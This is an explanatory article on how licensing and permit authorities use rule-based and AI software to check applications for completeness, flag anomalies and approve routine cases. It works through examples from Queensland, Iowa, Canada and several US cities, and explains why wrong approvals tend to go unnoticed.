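# Using AI to triage permit and licence applications: completeness checks, anomaly flags and wrong approvals that go unnoticed

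## How a licence application is decided and where automation enters

A licence is official permission to do something the law otherwise restricts, such as selling cooked food, driving a car or working in a foreign country. Authorities also call these permissions permits, visas, certificates or authorisations, and passport offices decide applications in much the same way. An applicant fills in a form and attaches evidence, an official checks both against the legal requirements, and the authority approves or refuses the application. Many authorities now use software to look for missing documents, flag unusual applications, send applications to different desks and sometimes approve simple ones without an official's involvement. Some of this software uses artificial intelligence, and much of it follows if-then rules. Either kind can approve an application that should have been refused, and the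 mistake is hard to notice because the applicant got what they asked for.

### One renewal, from form to inspection

The example in this section is a fictional Queensland café whose owner wants to renew an expiring food business licence for another year. The stages follow Queensland Health's *Local government assessment of applications for a licence under the Food Act* (2015), a guideline for the councils that issue these licences.

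The council must warn the owner at least 60 days before the licence expires. The owner then submits a fee and a signed form giving a name, the address of the premises, a short description of the business, any convictions and the term requested. The old licence stays in force until the council decides.

Next, someone at the council, or a program, checks that the application includes everything the form requires. If something is missing, the council asks for it, and if the owner does not answer within the stated period, the law treats the application as withdrawn.

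The substantive review begins only after that. The council must satisfy itself that both the applicant and the premises are suitable. Some businesses also need a food safety program, a written plan that identifies the hazards in the kitchen and explains how staff control each one. At renewal, the council may also consider inspection results from the current term and any unpaid fees.

A Queensland council normally has 30 days to decide a café's licence application. It can grant the licence, with or without conditions, or refuse it in a notice that gives reasons. If it misses the deadline, the law treats the application as refused, so a licence is granted only if a person or a program approves it.

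The new licence expires after at most three years (a stall at a music festival might get a week). Inspections follow, and Redland City Council in Queensland sets their frequency by the type of business and its record of compliance (*Licence renewals, inspections and complaints*). When staff decide a renewal from the papers, the next inspection may be the first time anyone compares the form with the kitchen.

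Now suppose that since last year the café has begun catering weddings at other sites. In Queensland, off-site catering requires a food safety program, and councils amend licences to cover it. The owner does not know this and leaves the description on the form as "café". Every field is filled in and the fee is paid.

### First applications, renewals and extensions

An authority deciding a first application has little or nothing on file and must establish who the applicant is and whether they qualify. A renewal gives an existing holder a new term. An extension makes a current permission last longer, often up to a limit. For example, a Queensland council can extend the provisional licence it gives to a café that still needs minor repairs, to a maximum of three months in total.

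Calling an application a renewal does not determine how much scrutiny it gets. Queensland councils apply the same criteria to a renewal as to a first application. In Britain, staff who want to refuse a passport renewal must consult the rules on withdrawing passports and may have to consider the effect on the customer, according to HM Passport Office's *Refusing passport applications and passport facilities* (2025). In practice, a renewal can be very simple. According to Logan City Council's *Renewal of food business licence*, the holder signs and returns a notice and pays the fee, and holders who pay through BPay need not return the notice.

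Renewals are automated partly because there are so many of them. As the number of licensed food businesses in India grew, officials spent more time scrutinising renewals. According to TaxGuru's *FSSAI*, a practitioner's summary, the national food safety authority (FSSAI) responded in January 2023 by granting renewals instantly, without review by an official, if the holder changed no details and the licence was not suspended or cancelled. The holder ticked a box to declare compliance. In March 2026 the authority ended renewals. Under the new rules, according to FSSAI's *FAQs on Food Safety and Standards (Licensing and Registration of Food Businesses)* (2026), a licence stays valid until it is suspended, cancelled or surrendered, and a computer-assisted system directs inspectors towards businesses with poor records.

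Authorities also expect to approve most of these applications. Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), the federal department that handles visas and passports, has a tool for visitor records, which let visitors stay longer. According to IRCC's *Advanced analytics and automation for processing applications*, the tool approves only cases that an officer would very likely approve, and officers approve most of the rest. A high approval rate makes automation look safe, perhaps safer than it is. If staff approve 98 of every 100 renewals, a program that approves all 100 will agree with them 98 times without finding any of the faults.

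A decision can also draw on data already on file. In the US state of Iowa, the Department of Revenue carries last year's information over to the renewal form for an alcohol licence, and the holder answers only some questions afresh. Iowa also renews certain licences each year on payment, without an official's approval. This system follows fixed rules and uses no AI. The statute, Iowa Legislature's *Expiration of licenses, permits, and certificates of compliance*, lists the conditions for a shop's licence. Most are facts that the state or a court already has on record: no suspension, no civil penalty, no pending proceeding, no bounced payment for liquor and no conviction under the alcohol laws. But the premises must also be a safe and proper place that conforms with all applicable laws, including health and fire regulations, and the state can know that only if somebody has checked.

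England's rules for businesses that work with animals address the same difficulty in the regulation headed *Conditions of grant or renewal of a licence*, which requires the local authority to have an inspector examine the premises before renewing a licence as well as before first granting one.

Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada first limited its online passport system to simplified renewals, which take fewer processing steps, from people with an established passport history. The tool described in the Government of Canada's *Automation to help process adult passport renewal applications* also handles only adult renewals. Officers still decide every first application, every child's application and every complex file.

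### Four jobs for software

The completeness check comes first and tests whether the required forms, documents and fields are present and readable. Several American cities now use AI to run this check on building permit applications before staff see the plans, according to Stateline's *Cities turn to AI to speed housing permitting* (2026).

A compliance check tests whether what the application proposes or states meets the legal requirements. The food safety program, for example, passes the completeness check if the applicant has attached a file of that name and it opens, so a sushi bar would pass with a program copied from a bakery. To pass the compliance check, the program has to identify the hazards of this particular kitchen and provide for controlling and monitoring them, and the council has to judge that it is likely to work.

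An anomaly flag marks an application that looks unusual or matches a known warning sign. For example, the café's telephone number might match that of a business whose licence the council cancelled last year. The flag is meant to bring the application to a person's attention and does not decide the outcome.

The remaining job is routing or approving. Routing means sending applications to different queues or staff according to their features. IRCC may sort a study permit application as less complex if the applicant is under 21, has supplied every required document and has nothing adverse on file. An officer then decides it. If no person reviews the applications in a queue, the sorting rule decides them. This is automatic approval, a favourable decision on all or part of an application without a person examining that part. Canada's tools mostly approve eligibility alone and leave the security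 checks and the final decision to an officer.

*AI and Automation for Immigration Decisions* (2026), a ministerial briefing note from Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC), lists approving eligibility, distributing cases and identifying applications for extra verification as separate uses. The distinction matters because Canada requires an impact assessment for tools that make or recommend a decision about a client, but not for tools that only route cases.

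### Three kinds of software

Staff can write fixed rules by hand, as they do for Iowa's renewals and for Canada's electronic travel authorisation, the clearance that many air travellers need. Anyone with access to the rules can work out why a case passed. Such rules work poorly for legal words like "suitable" and for situations their writers didn't foresee.

A statistical model trained on many decided applications estimates how likely an officer would be to approve a similar one. It predicts the officer's decision, which may differ from the correct decision. If officers overlooked a defect for years, the files record those cases as ordinary approvals, and a model trained on them will treat the defect as harmless.

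Language and vision models read documents. They can extract a date from a scanned certificate or check that a passport photograph meets the standard. IRCC's *Artificial Intelligence Strategy* also describes experiments with machine learning that looks for signs of manipulation in bank statements and academic records. Reading errors affect later steps. If the model misreads an expiry date, the system will apply a correct rule to the wrong date.

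Many systems combine these kinds of software. In 2017 IRCC's senior management approved a plan to have AI models generate if-then rules for visitor visas, and the department has since used the approach on more than 7 million applications across several programmes. Lawyers, policy staff, migration officers and data analysts review the rules before use, and the system cannot add rules by itself. The software therefore applies fixed rules to each application, some of which were generated by machine learning.

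Asking whether a system uses AI is therefore less useful than it seems. IRCC's *CIMM* (2023), a written reply to a member of parliament, marks the department's visitor record system as using AI and its system for work permits inside Canada as not using it. Both systems approve the eligibility of routine applicants. The examples below, mostly from the Government of Canada's *Uses of technology across the department*, show that the job and the kind of software vary independently.

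| System | Job | Origin of its rules |
|---|---|---|
| Iowa alcohol licence renewals | Approves the renewal | Statute |
| Canada, electronic travel authorisation | Approves some applications outright | Officers |
| Canada, work permit extensions | Approves eligibility in routine cases | Officers |
| Canada, visitor records | Approves eligibility in routine cases, routes the rest | Officers and machine learning |
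| Canada, study permit triage | Routes only | Officers |
| Canada, Integrity Trends Analysis Tool | Finds fraud patterns, which the department uses to pick cases for verification | Machine learning |

### Two ways to err, and why only one draws complaints

A check can err by missing a defect, as with the café's wedding catering, or by raising a needless flag on something that was in order. Evaluators often call these errors false positives and false negatives, but they do not agree on which is which. A missed defect is a false positive if "positive" means that the application passed, but a false negative if it means that the check found a fault.

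In the Canadian and Iowan systems, a needless flag rarely does more than delay the applicant. IRCC trains its officers not to treat the tool's failure to approve a case as a reason to refuse it. When a licence drops out of Iowa's automatic scheme, the holder files an ordinary renewal, which officials review. The Iowa Department of Revenue states that this is not a denial.

Authorities tend to hear about wrong refusals because applicants have good reason to challenge them. At HM Passport Office, an examiner who wants to refuse someone on nationality grounds must record the reasons and send the case to a team leader for review. If the refusal is still wrong, the applicant can complain to the office, go to their member of parliament or an ombudsman, or bring a court case.

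Nobody challenges the café's approval. The owner has no reason to appeal and may not know that anything is wrong, the wedding guests never knew there was an application, and the council has collected its fee and closed the file. This is a silent error, a wrong approval that produces no complaint, appeal or alarm when it happens. Guests may fall ill in the spring, or an inspector may ask about the van outside, but by then months have passed since the failed check. Some wrong approvals draw complaints immediately, as when a neighbour objects to a building permit in the week the city issues it.

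A missed defect becomes a silent error when the application is approved and nobody has caught the defect. If the completeness check overlooks a blank page but an official spots it the next day, little harm follows. Staff made silent errors long before they had software to help them.

IRCC's tools never refuse an application or recommend refusing one, and Iowa's renewal program can only renew a licence or send it back to officials. This protects applicants from being refused by a machine, but it also means that any wrong final decision the software makes on its own is an approval, which the applicant will not report.

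Renewals can then repeat the error. Where the authority copies last year's answers onto the new form, as Iowa does, "café" will appear there again, and the mistaken approval will be part of the record that supports the next approval.

An authority can look for wrong approvals without waiting for a complaint. US law requires the Social Security Administration to review at least half of state agencies' approvals of first claims for disability benefits before it acts on them. The agency says the reviews are meant to ensure accuracy and prevent erroneous payments. Wrongly approving a benefit costs the government money. Licensing authorities mostly lack this motive to check, because they collect a fee even when they wrongly approve a licence, and other people bear the harm.

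## Checking applications before staff review them

The café's renewal form is short enough for a clerk to check in a minute that every field is filled in. Building permit applications are much longer, and in cities that have counted, most arrive incomplete. Denver accepts about 37% on the first round, according to Stateline. In Bellevue, near Seattle, 78% of 276 recent residential applications lacked at least one required document, and each resubmission added two to four weeks, according to the City of Bellevue's *Transforming Bellevue’s Permitting System*.

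For this reason several cities now offer a pre-check. The applicant uploads the plans and forms to a website, software lists the faults it finds, and the applicant fixes them before applying. Seattle, Honolulu and Toronto have all used a product called CivCheck, and Seattle has published the most detailed account of how well it works.

### How a pre-check works

A fictional homeowner in Seattle wants to build a cottage in the back garden of a lot that slopes steeply at one end.

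Before the software can check applications, city staff and the vendor have to list the requirements it will test. Seattle's list had 34 completeness checks and 67 compliance checks, according to the city's *CivCheck AI Pre-Screening Pilot Report*. The completeness checks test, for example, whether the application includes a site plan and a rat abatement declaration, and whether each sheet has a scale and a stamp. The compliance checks compare the design with the city's codes, for example on the width of a staircase or the share of the lot that buildings cover. Such a list leaves out some legal requirements, and the software will not detect violations of those.

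A language model can help draw up the list of rules to check. Voboril (2026), in *LLM-Based Policy Compliance Verification of Loan Applications*, had a model read 90 paragraphs of lending policy at Erste Bank in Austria and extract the rules that a loan application must satisfy. Five runs produced 34 to 36 rules each, and every run included all 16 rules that an expert considered critical. Experts can correct the list before the bank uses it.

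Each requirement then needs a condition for when it applies. For the cottage, the rule might be that a lot with a steep slope needs a topographic survey. If the condition is too narrow, the homeowner gets no warning about a missing survey, and if it is too broad, the homeowner pays for a survey the project doesn't need. Seattle's staff sometimes struggled to define which cases required which documents. One Seattle homeowner told the city that a contractor had to measure every tree on the property, although none stood in the building area.

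Some requirements are hard to turn into automated checks because they are ambiguous. *CTRAG* (Roman, Rafferty and Devereux, 2026) cites research showing that drafters leave some rules vague to preserve flexibility, while others are vague by accident. A programmer who replaces "adequate ventilation" with a number is making a decision that the law left to an official.

CivCheck next uses AI to extract facts from the homeowner's PDFs, such as the lot's area, the cottage's height and the absence of a survey. Drawings are harder to read than forms because the software has to work out which line a number measures.

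AI models have become much better at reading drawings. *AECV-Bench* (Kondratenko, Birhane and colleagues, January 2026) found that models read the text on drawings with up to 95% accuracy but often counted the doors and windows correctly only 40% to 55% of the time. By November, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 93% to 95% of the questions about civil engineering drawings in *CivilCADBench* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026). The best model with freely downloadable weights scored about 60%. The two tests differ, so the scores do not directly measure progress.

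Zheng and colleagues used clean plots, but applicants also send scans. Seattle's reviewers complained that CivCheck failed to recognise text in images. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes a Portuguese grant scheme in which about 10% of the documents came in file types that the software did not support. Blurry scans lowered the software's accuracy on others.

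The software also has to find the right page. *AEC-Bench* (Mankodiya, Gallik and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI agents could find planted errors, such as mismatched labels, in real drawing sets. The agents, which ran on models older than the current generation, often failed because they could not find the relevant sheet. When the researchers gave them tools that extracted the text, layout and cross-references, scores on technical questions about details rose by an average of 32 percentage points.

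Once it has the facts, CivCheck applies fixed rules to them. *Automatic Building Code Review* (2025) proposes a similar method, in which language models extract the data and COMcheck, an energy-code program from the US Department of Energy, determines compliance. A language model interprets the building code only where COMcheck's coverage is incomplete or ambiguous.

One reason not to let the model give the verdict is that applying engineering knowledge to a drawing is harder than reading the drawing. In July 2026, *MMArch* (Du, An and colleagues, 2026) tested models on questions that required both, using figures from research papers. The best model got 52% right, and human experts got 95%. Newer models may do better.

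Finally, the homeowner gets a report. Toronto's version labels each result "likely compliant", "needs attention" or "not compliant". If an item needs attention, the applicant can point to where the information appears in the plans, upload a corrected file or explain why the requirement does not apply. Staff can overrule the software when they review the application.

### Documents that are present but wrong

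A completeness check does not show that a document is genuine. Seattle's list includes "sheet stamps" and "form signatures", but a check for a stamp would pass a drawing with an engineer's stamp copied from another project. Someone would have to check with the engineer to discover that the stamp was copied.

Out-of-date documents are easier to catch if someone has written a rule for them. The Portuguese scheme requires a property record no more than six months old. In a sample report from Marques and colleagues, the software compares the record's date with the application's, finds a gap of eight months and refers the item to a reviewer.

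Software can also compare documents with each other and flag mismatches, such as an invoice for €1,323 when the form lists €1,254. This works well against typing errors but less well against fraud, because an applicant who invents an invoice will presumably copy the same amount onto the form. Detecting a fake invoice takes information from outside the application. In Seattle's trial, CivCheck had no link to the city's maps or permit history, so if the homeowner's site plan left out the slope, the software might have had no way to detect that a survey was needed.

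Pre-checks also give applicants a list of what the software tests, and Toronto's applicants can upload a corrected file for another check. The tool is meant to work this way, and it helps honest applicants most, but it also helps anyone who only wants the paperwork to look right.

### Seattle's trial at intake

Seattle tested CivCheck between March and October 2025 on applications for smaller homes, such as houses, townhouses and backyard cottages. The company's employees loaded real applications into the software and city staff examined the results, but no applicants used it.

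The city reviews applications in two phases. At intake, staff check mainly that the application is complete. In plan review, several teams compare the design with the codes. For the intake test, the company ran its 34 checks on 29 projects that staff had recently finished screening. Staff had logged 90 reasons for rejecting these applications, 35 of which concerned matters that the checks did not cover. CivCheck found 48 of the other 55 and missed 7.

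The city's headline figure of 87% (48 out of 55) measures how well the software performs the checks it has. For the homeowner, who wants to know whether a clean report means a complete application, the better figure is 53% (48 out of 90). The sample is also small, so even if each of the 55 reasons were an independent test, the true rate behind the 87% could plausibly be anywhere from 76% to 94%.

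CivCheck also flagged four applications for lacking a topographic survey. Projects like these typically need one, but staff had used their discretion to waive it. One site had steep slopes, but all the work was inside an existing basement. The intake staff consulted the geotechnical team and confirmed that the slopes were not relevant to the project.

Fixed rules handle such cases badly. Seattle could add an exception for basements, but the next waiver will probably have a different reason. Dawn Takeuchi Apuna, who directs Honolulu's permitting department, told Stateline that AI may not be able to judge the greyer areas of a project, such as unusual site conditions. If Seattle made applicants pass every check, the basement's owner would have to pay for an unnecessary survey. The city suggests letting applications proceed when they pass most of the checks, and one architect it interviewed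 wanted access to a person who could override the software.

Waiving a required survey is a decision about a legal requirement. If the software accepts the applicant's explanation for omitting the survey and nobody at the city reads it, the applicant has in effect waived the requirement.

The city's report says applicants could save 46 days at intake. The city modelled this figure from past projects by estimating how long each phase would have taken if applicants had corrected faults in advance.

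| | Actual | With the trial's checks | With the wider automation the city projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intake, median days | 54.5 | 29 | 8 |
| Intake, average review cycles | 2.55 | 1.75 | 1 |
| Plan review, median days | 161 | 146 | 117 |
| Plan review, median correction cycles | 3.72 | 3.39 | 2.72 |

The 46-day saving is the difference between 54.5 days and 8. To achieve it, the software would have to perform every intake check, and applicants would have to fix every fault before applying. With the 34 checks the company set up, the modelled saving is about 25 days. Plan review gains proportionally less because an average of six teams work on it in parallel, and speeding up one doesn't shorten the review if the others are slower.

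### Seattle's trial in plan review

The second test covered 57 applications. Staff did their normal review first and then looked at CivCheck's results for 1,262 individual checks. CivCheck and the reviewers agreed on 91.7% of the checks. CivCheck passed something the reviewers wanted corrected in 6.4% (about 81 checks) and flagged something they approved in 1.9% (about 24 checks).

These are shares of all checks, including the many on things that applicants got right. Judging the risk of a wrong approval requires the share of defects that the software missed, which the city does not report. If the reviewers required corrections on 200 of the 1,262 checks, CivCheck would have missed 81 of them, or about 40%. In that case, a program that passed everything would have agreed with the reviewers 84% of the time. If there were 400 corrections, CivCheck would have missed about 20%.

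The city also reports 93.1% agreement, a figure that counts every check on which reviewers left no feedback as agreement. But reviewers commented on only 86 checks, and their final decisions differed from CivCheck's on about 105, so at least 19 disagreements drew no comment.

Some of these defects are dangerous. In a sample of applications, 44% had errors involving smoke alarms, and 75% proposed covering more of the lot than allowed. Neighbours may object to a house that is too big for its lot, but not to a smoke alarm missing from the drawings.

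Seattle's report recommends a further pilot with real applicants, who would take part voluntarily. It would check applications only for completeness, partly because the effect on plan review is harder to predict and partly because applicants might misunderstand what passing a compliance check means.

### From one document to a whole application

Bellevue works with a different company, Govstream.ai, whose software tells applicants which documents their project needs. In a test, the company ran 276 residential building permits from 2025 through the software, which correctly identified 96% of the required documents. The share of applications complete on first submission rose from 22% to 67%. In the same test on 265 tree removal permits, the software identified 86% of the documents, and the share of complete applications rose from 40% to 76%.

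It may seem odd that 96% accuracy leaves a third of the building applications incomplete. But an application is complete only if every document is there. Suppose it needs ten documents, and the software identifies each one with probability 0.96, independently of the others. The probability that it identifies all ten is

0.96¹⁰ ≈ 0.66

so about one application in three would still lack something. With twenty documents, more than half would. Tree permits presumably need fewer documents, and for two documents at 86% the formula gives 74%, close to Bellevue's result. Govstream.ai does not give the number of documents per application, so the ten and the two are guesses.

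In practice, errors are rarely independent. If the software misunderstands one unusual project, it may miss four documents there and none in the next nine applications. More applications are then complete than the formula predicts, and the incomplete ones have more errors.

In Seattle's plan review, the 1,262 checks come to about 22 per application. If the software wrongly passes 6.4% of them, the average application would have 1.4 missed corrections. If the errors are independent, about 23% of applications would have no missed corrections.

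Bellevue's results come from a case study by Govstream.ai. It describes the change as "from 22% before Govstream.ai to 67% today", but this came from replaying old permits, and the 67% seems to hold only if applicants would have supplied everything the software asked for. The company also adjusted the rules between rounds of testing. If it used the same permits each time, the software may do worse on new ones. The case study also doesn't say how many documents the software requested unnecessarily, which matters because a program that asked every applicant for every possible document would identify 100% of the required ones.

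The replay showed that about one in five tree permit applications never led to a permit, often because the applicant had chosen the wrong permit type or needed no permit at all. A list of documents can't solve this problem.

### Honolulu and Toronto

Since 1 September 2026, Honolulu has rejected applications for most home building projects unless the applicant has first completed the CivCheck pre-check, according to the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP to require CivCheck for eligible residential projects beginning Sept. 1* (2026). The requirement covers only the first submission, and staff still carry out the official plan review.

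The city supports this policy with a comparison in the Honolulu Department of Planning and Permitting's *DPP Launches Priority Review to fast-track permits using CivCheck*, which covers 19 permits whose applicants had used CivCheck and 17 whose applicants had not. The CivCheck permits averaged 32.5 days in review, 7.7 required corrections and 1.4 review cycles. The others averaged 73 days, 23.5 corrections and 3.4 cycles.

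The department attributes these differences to CivCheck, but the comparison had no proper control group. CivCheck was voluntary at the time, and the applicants who chose to use it may be the ones who prepare careful plans anyway. The comparison includes only the 19 applications with comparable data, out of more than 50 that had gone through CivCheck.

Honolulu had also recently replaced its whole permit system, which caused separate delays. Newsday reported on an application that spent 47 days in a review that now typically takes 12. If some of the 17 comparison permits date from that period, CivCheck did not cause all of the difference.

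Later figures will be even harder to interpret. Before the requirement took effect, the department gave CivCheck users priority in the queue, which would have shortened their waits even if the software had no effect. Now everyone eligible has to use it, so there are no similar applicants to compare them with.

Toronto has been more cautious. In August, the City of Toronto (2026) launched a voluntary pre-check as a one-year pilot for residential buildings with no more than two units. Applicants who use it submit the report with their application, but staff still review every application in full. The city plans to assess applicants' experience, the quality of applications and the effect on review times. These measures could show whether the pre-check saves time, but not whether staff have begun to overlook more problems.

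### Checks that replace part of the review

Marques and colleagues describe a Portuguese scheme that offered refunds for home improvements such as new windows or solar panels. It received about 80,000 claims, with eleven documents each on average, and reviewers had to work through a checklist of more than 80 items. A new system now does part of this work. A language model extracts details from the documents, and the software compares them with the form. It labels matching items "No Verification Needed" so that reviewers can skip them and check only the mismatches by hand.

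When Marques and colleagues tested the software on 200 claims, 88% of its outputs were accurate, and reviewers could skip about 76% of the field checks. They found few cases in which the software had missed a real error. Reviewers' productivity rose by about 20%.

The team gave priority to avoiding needless flags because each one made extra work for the reviewers. That choice is understandable, and it shows that there is more pressure to avoid needless flags than to avoid missed defects, which make no extra work for anyone at the time.

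The appeal rate also fell, from 25.8% to 20.4%. This may mean that reviewers made fewer mistakes, as Marques and colleagues infer. But it could also mean that reviewers wrongly approved more claims, since people mostly appeal when they get less than they asked for.

The Erste Bank prototype errs in the other direction and tended to flag too much. Voboril had a language model, rather than fixed code, decide whether each loan application met each rule. It made 396 checks on 11 applications and found 290 compliant. It flagged 11 of the 13 policy exceptions that the bank already knew about, and some that staff had overlooked, such as missing collateral. It missed one of the known exceptions because the application also listed conditions from an earlier loan, and the model could not match them to the right loan. An expert examined only selected findings, so the rate of needless flags is unknown.

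Licensing authorities could adopt this design's option for the model to answer "missing information" or "manual review required", as well as "compliant" or "non-compliant". The model gave one of those first two answers 27 times. A model that has to choose between pass and fail must guess in such cases. Roman and colleagues scored their system on pass or fail alone, using 240 questions about a company's documents. They report a recall of 85%, which they treat as the share of non-compliance the system caught. If so, it would miss about 15 of every 100 failures.

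### Why full review matters and how it can shrink

A pre-check before a full review gives the city a second chance to find each fault. If the pre-check replaces the review, the city has only one chance, and none for faults that are not on the pre-check's list. To estimate the difference roughly from Seattle's intake figures, suppose a batch of applications contains 90 faults like the ones staff logged, applicants fix everything CivCheck finds, and staff overlook one in ten of the faults they look for.

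| Arrangement | Faults that get through |
|---|---|
| Full staff review only | 9 |
| CivCheck, then full staff review | 4 |
| CivCheck, then staff review of the listed items only | 36 |
| CivCheck only | 42 |

The assumption that staff overlook one in ten is invented, but the order of the rows stays the same unless they overlook more than about four in ten. Seattle, Honolulu and Toronto keep the full review for house plans, though some American authorities issue solar permits instantly.

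A city could move from the second row of the table to the third without anyone deciding it should. When asked about checklists in a focus group, Seattle's own staff named the risk of "reviewers focusing only on listed items" and worried that applicants would assume the checklist replaced the code. The city hopes for the opposite effect, and one reviewer said that CivCheck left more time for complicated issues. But reviewers under pressure to clear a backlog may use the saved time to close more files. Automation bias, the tendency to scrutinise a machine's output less than the case deserves, makes this more likely.

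Marques and colleagues have some evidence that reviewers can follow a machine closely, from a second system they built to draft summaries of companies' applications for business funding. Summaries that reviewers wrote without the software had an average similarity of 0.77 to the software's own, on a measure with a maximum of 1. When reviewers had its help, the average rose to 0.99. Marques and colleagues describe this as better alignment between the tool and the reviewers, but a simpler explanation is that the reviewers kept the software's text almost unchanged. The 0.99 average comes from only 11 applications, and the summaries may still have been good.

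Honolulu might not notice if its reviewers started to rely on CivCheck and look at plans less carefully. Plans that have completed the pre-check carry a CivCheck watermark, so reviewers can see which ones the software has examined. The department counts a fall in corrections as a success, but corrections would also fall if reviewers were less careful.

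## Flagging unusual applications

The café's renewal would pass the checks described so far. The form is complete and nothing on it breaks a rule, because the owner left out the weddings. The council will discover them only if it has a reason to look beyond the form. Anomaly flags are meant to provide that reason by picking out applications that deserve a phone call, a document check or an early inspection.

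### Warning signs, registers and shared details

The simplest flags come from a list of warning signs written by staff. A council might flag every food business that has changed its name twice in a year. Staff can add a new sign on the day they learn of a new trick. But like other fixed rules, the list misses whatever its writers did not foresee. The Home Office, Britain's interior ministry, changes its risk profiles when it sees visa holders abusing the rules, but with an "inevitable time-lag", according to the Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of overstayers*.

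Software can also compare an application with records held elsewhere. *Feds use artificial intelligence to hunt for fraud in immigration applications* (Reevely, 2023) reported that a few hundred students may have entered Canada with forged letters of acceptance. The immigration department, IRCC, discovered the forgeries only years later, when the students applied for permanent residence. Since December 2023 it has asked the school to confirm every letter, which can expose a forgery however convincing it looks. According to the Government of Canada, IRCC checked 650,808 letters in 2024, and schools answered "no match" for 14,255 of them (2.2%). An officer then reviews the file.

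Matching works only if the two records share a detail. *An inspection of entry clearance processing operations in Croydon and Istanbul* (Bolt, 2017), a report by the UK's immigration inspector, describes a visitor who got a visa although the Home Office had refused two earlier applications. The date of birth on the new form matched nothing on file, and staff had not searched for the different date the visitor had given before. Fingerprints revealed the earlier refusals.

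Privacy law can also limit matching. IRCC's *SECD* (2026), a briefing for a parliamentary committee, warns that one part of the department may notice conflicting details in an application but be unable to share them quickly with another. In the café's case, there is also no register of wedding caterers to match against.

A third source of flags is comparison with other applications. The software puts names, addresses and telephone numbers into a standard form, so that "12 High St" matches "12 High Street", and then groups applications that share a detail. Suppose 30 restaurants submit food safety programs with the same three spelling mistakes. Each program looks fine alone, but together they suggest that somebody is selling copies, though there may be an innocent explanation, such as a franchise that gives all its branches the same template. This method can't detect a person who acts alone,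 or a fraud ring before its second application arrives.

### A simple outlier score

All of these methods look for something specific. An outlier score measures how far an application lies from what is usual, whatever the reason. The simplest one is the z-score,

z = (x − μ) / σ

where x is the value on the form, μ is the average for comparable cases and σ is the standard deviation, a measure of how widely those cases vary. Jurkevicius and Hsu (2026), in *Automated Call for Action*, use it to screen pollution incidents at two Dutch coke plants. In their example, an air monitor records 48.26 micrograms of fine dust per cubic metre. Its average over the past 30 days is 24.3 and the standard deviation is 12.1, so z = (48.26 − 24.3) / 12.1 = 1.98. The reading is about two standard deviations above normal for that monitor.

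Now suppose the council asks every café how many meals it serves in a week. The average is 400, the standard deviation is 150, and the council flags any café with a z-score above 3, or more than 850 meals. A café beside the railway station reports 1,000 meals, which gives it a z-score of 4, so the council visits it, although it has done nothing wrong. The café with the wedding business reports 550 meals, 420 served on its premises and 130 at weddings. Its z-score is 1, so the council does not flag it.

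The result depends on the comparison group. Jurkevicius and Hsu compare each monitor only with its own recent past. If the council did the same, and the wedding café's figure had previously varied by about 20 meals from year to year, the jump of 130 would give a z-score of 6.5. But Jurkevicius and Hsu require at least 72 earlier readings to calculate a score, and a café that renews once a year may have three or four.

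### Canada's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool

A trained risk score uses past cases to identify combinations of features that tend to accompany bad outcomes, which can include patterns no official has thought of. Its results depend heavily on which outcomes it learns from. Some of IRCC's models, described earlier, predict whether an officer would approve a case. The department's Integrity Trends Analysis Tool uses machine learning to look for fraud, based on cases in which officers confirmed that an applicant had tried to misuse a programme, according to IRCC's *Question Period Note* (2026) on AI and automation.

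The tool covers temporary residence applications. IRCC's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2022), a form that Canadian departments publish for such systems, describes the tool's purpose as automating "the identification and assessment of fraud risks". The department rated the tool's impact at level 2 out of 4.

It works in four steps:

1. The tool searches old applications with bad outcomes for patterns.
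2. It compares new applications with those patterns and flags the ones that match.
3. Staff in a separate risk assessment unit look at the flags and decide whether to verify anything, for example by asking a bank whether a statement is genuine.
4. The officer who decides the application sees the result of the verification, but not the flag.

The separation in the last two steps is a sensible precaution against automation bias. An officer who knew that the software had flagged an applicant might read the file with suspicion. The officer also can't infer a flag from a check, because the unit verifies other applications without the tool's information, according to IRCC's *Tools that protect the security of our immigration system*.

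Renée Sieber, who studies AI policy at McGill University, told Reevely that the key characteristics in such data would be location, age and gender, and that the tool might repeat systemic errors faster. But removing those characteristics could remove information that matters to a decision. The assessment mentions procedures for testing the data for bias, but the department had not made them public. Reevely asked how many files the tool had flagged and got no answer.

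### How many flags are right

Improper renewals are rare, which limits what any detector can achieve. For example, an authority might receive 50,000 renewals a year, of which 200 are improper, and use a detector that catches 70% of the improper ones and wrongly flags 3% of the rest.

| | Improper | Proper | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 140 | 1,494 | 1,634 |
| Cleared | 60 | 48,306 | 48,366 |
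| Total | 200 | 49,800 | 50,000 |

Only 140 of the 1,634 flags (8.6%) are right. The detector wrongly flags a small share of proper renewals, but there are 249 proper renewals for every improper one, so wrong flags outnumber right ones. If 2,000 of the 50,000 renewals were improper, about 49% of the same detector's flags would be right.

The detector is still useful, because the authority would wrongly approve one renewal in 250 without it. With it, the residual error rate, the share of the cleared group that should not have been cleared, is 60 in 48,366, or about one in 800. This assumes that staff recognise all 140 improper renewals when they review the flags, but they may miss some, since a reviewer can easily skim a file after opening eleven harmless ones.

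Overall accuracy is as uninformative here as in Seattle's trial: the detector scores 97%, and a program that flagged nothing would score 99.6%.

Two figures are needed to judge a detector's accuracy, the share of its flags that are correct and the share of improper cases it catches. No licensing authority appears to have published either figure for its risk flags. The closest available figure is the 2.2% of Canadian acceptance letters with no match, but that is only the rate at which the check raises flags, and some of those letters may have been genuine.

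### Where to set the threshold

Most detectors produce a score, and someone has to decide how high it must be to trigger a flag. The table below compares three thresholds for the same 50,000 renewals. It assumes that the scores of proper and improper renewals follow two overlapping bell curves of equal width, placed so that the middle row matches the example above.

| Threshold | Proper renewals flagged | Improper renewals caught | Flags to review | Flags that are right | Improper renewals cleared |
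|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 1% | 53% | 604 | 17.5% | 94 |
| Middle | 3% | 70% | 1,634 | 8.6% | 60 |
| Low | 10% | 87% | 5,154 | 3.4% | 26 |

Moving from the high threshold to the middle one adds 1,030 reviews and catches 34 more improper renewals, or about 30 reviews for each one caught. Moving from the middle threshold to the low one catches another 34, but takes about 104 reviews for each. Whether the extra reviews are worthwhile depends on how much harm an improper renewal can do. An authority might reasonably use the low threshold to catch bus drivers who hide a heart condition, but not cafés that forget to mention their catering.

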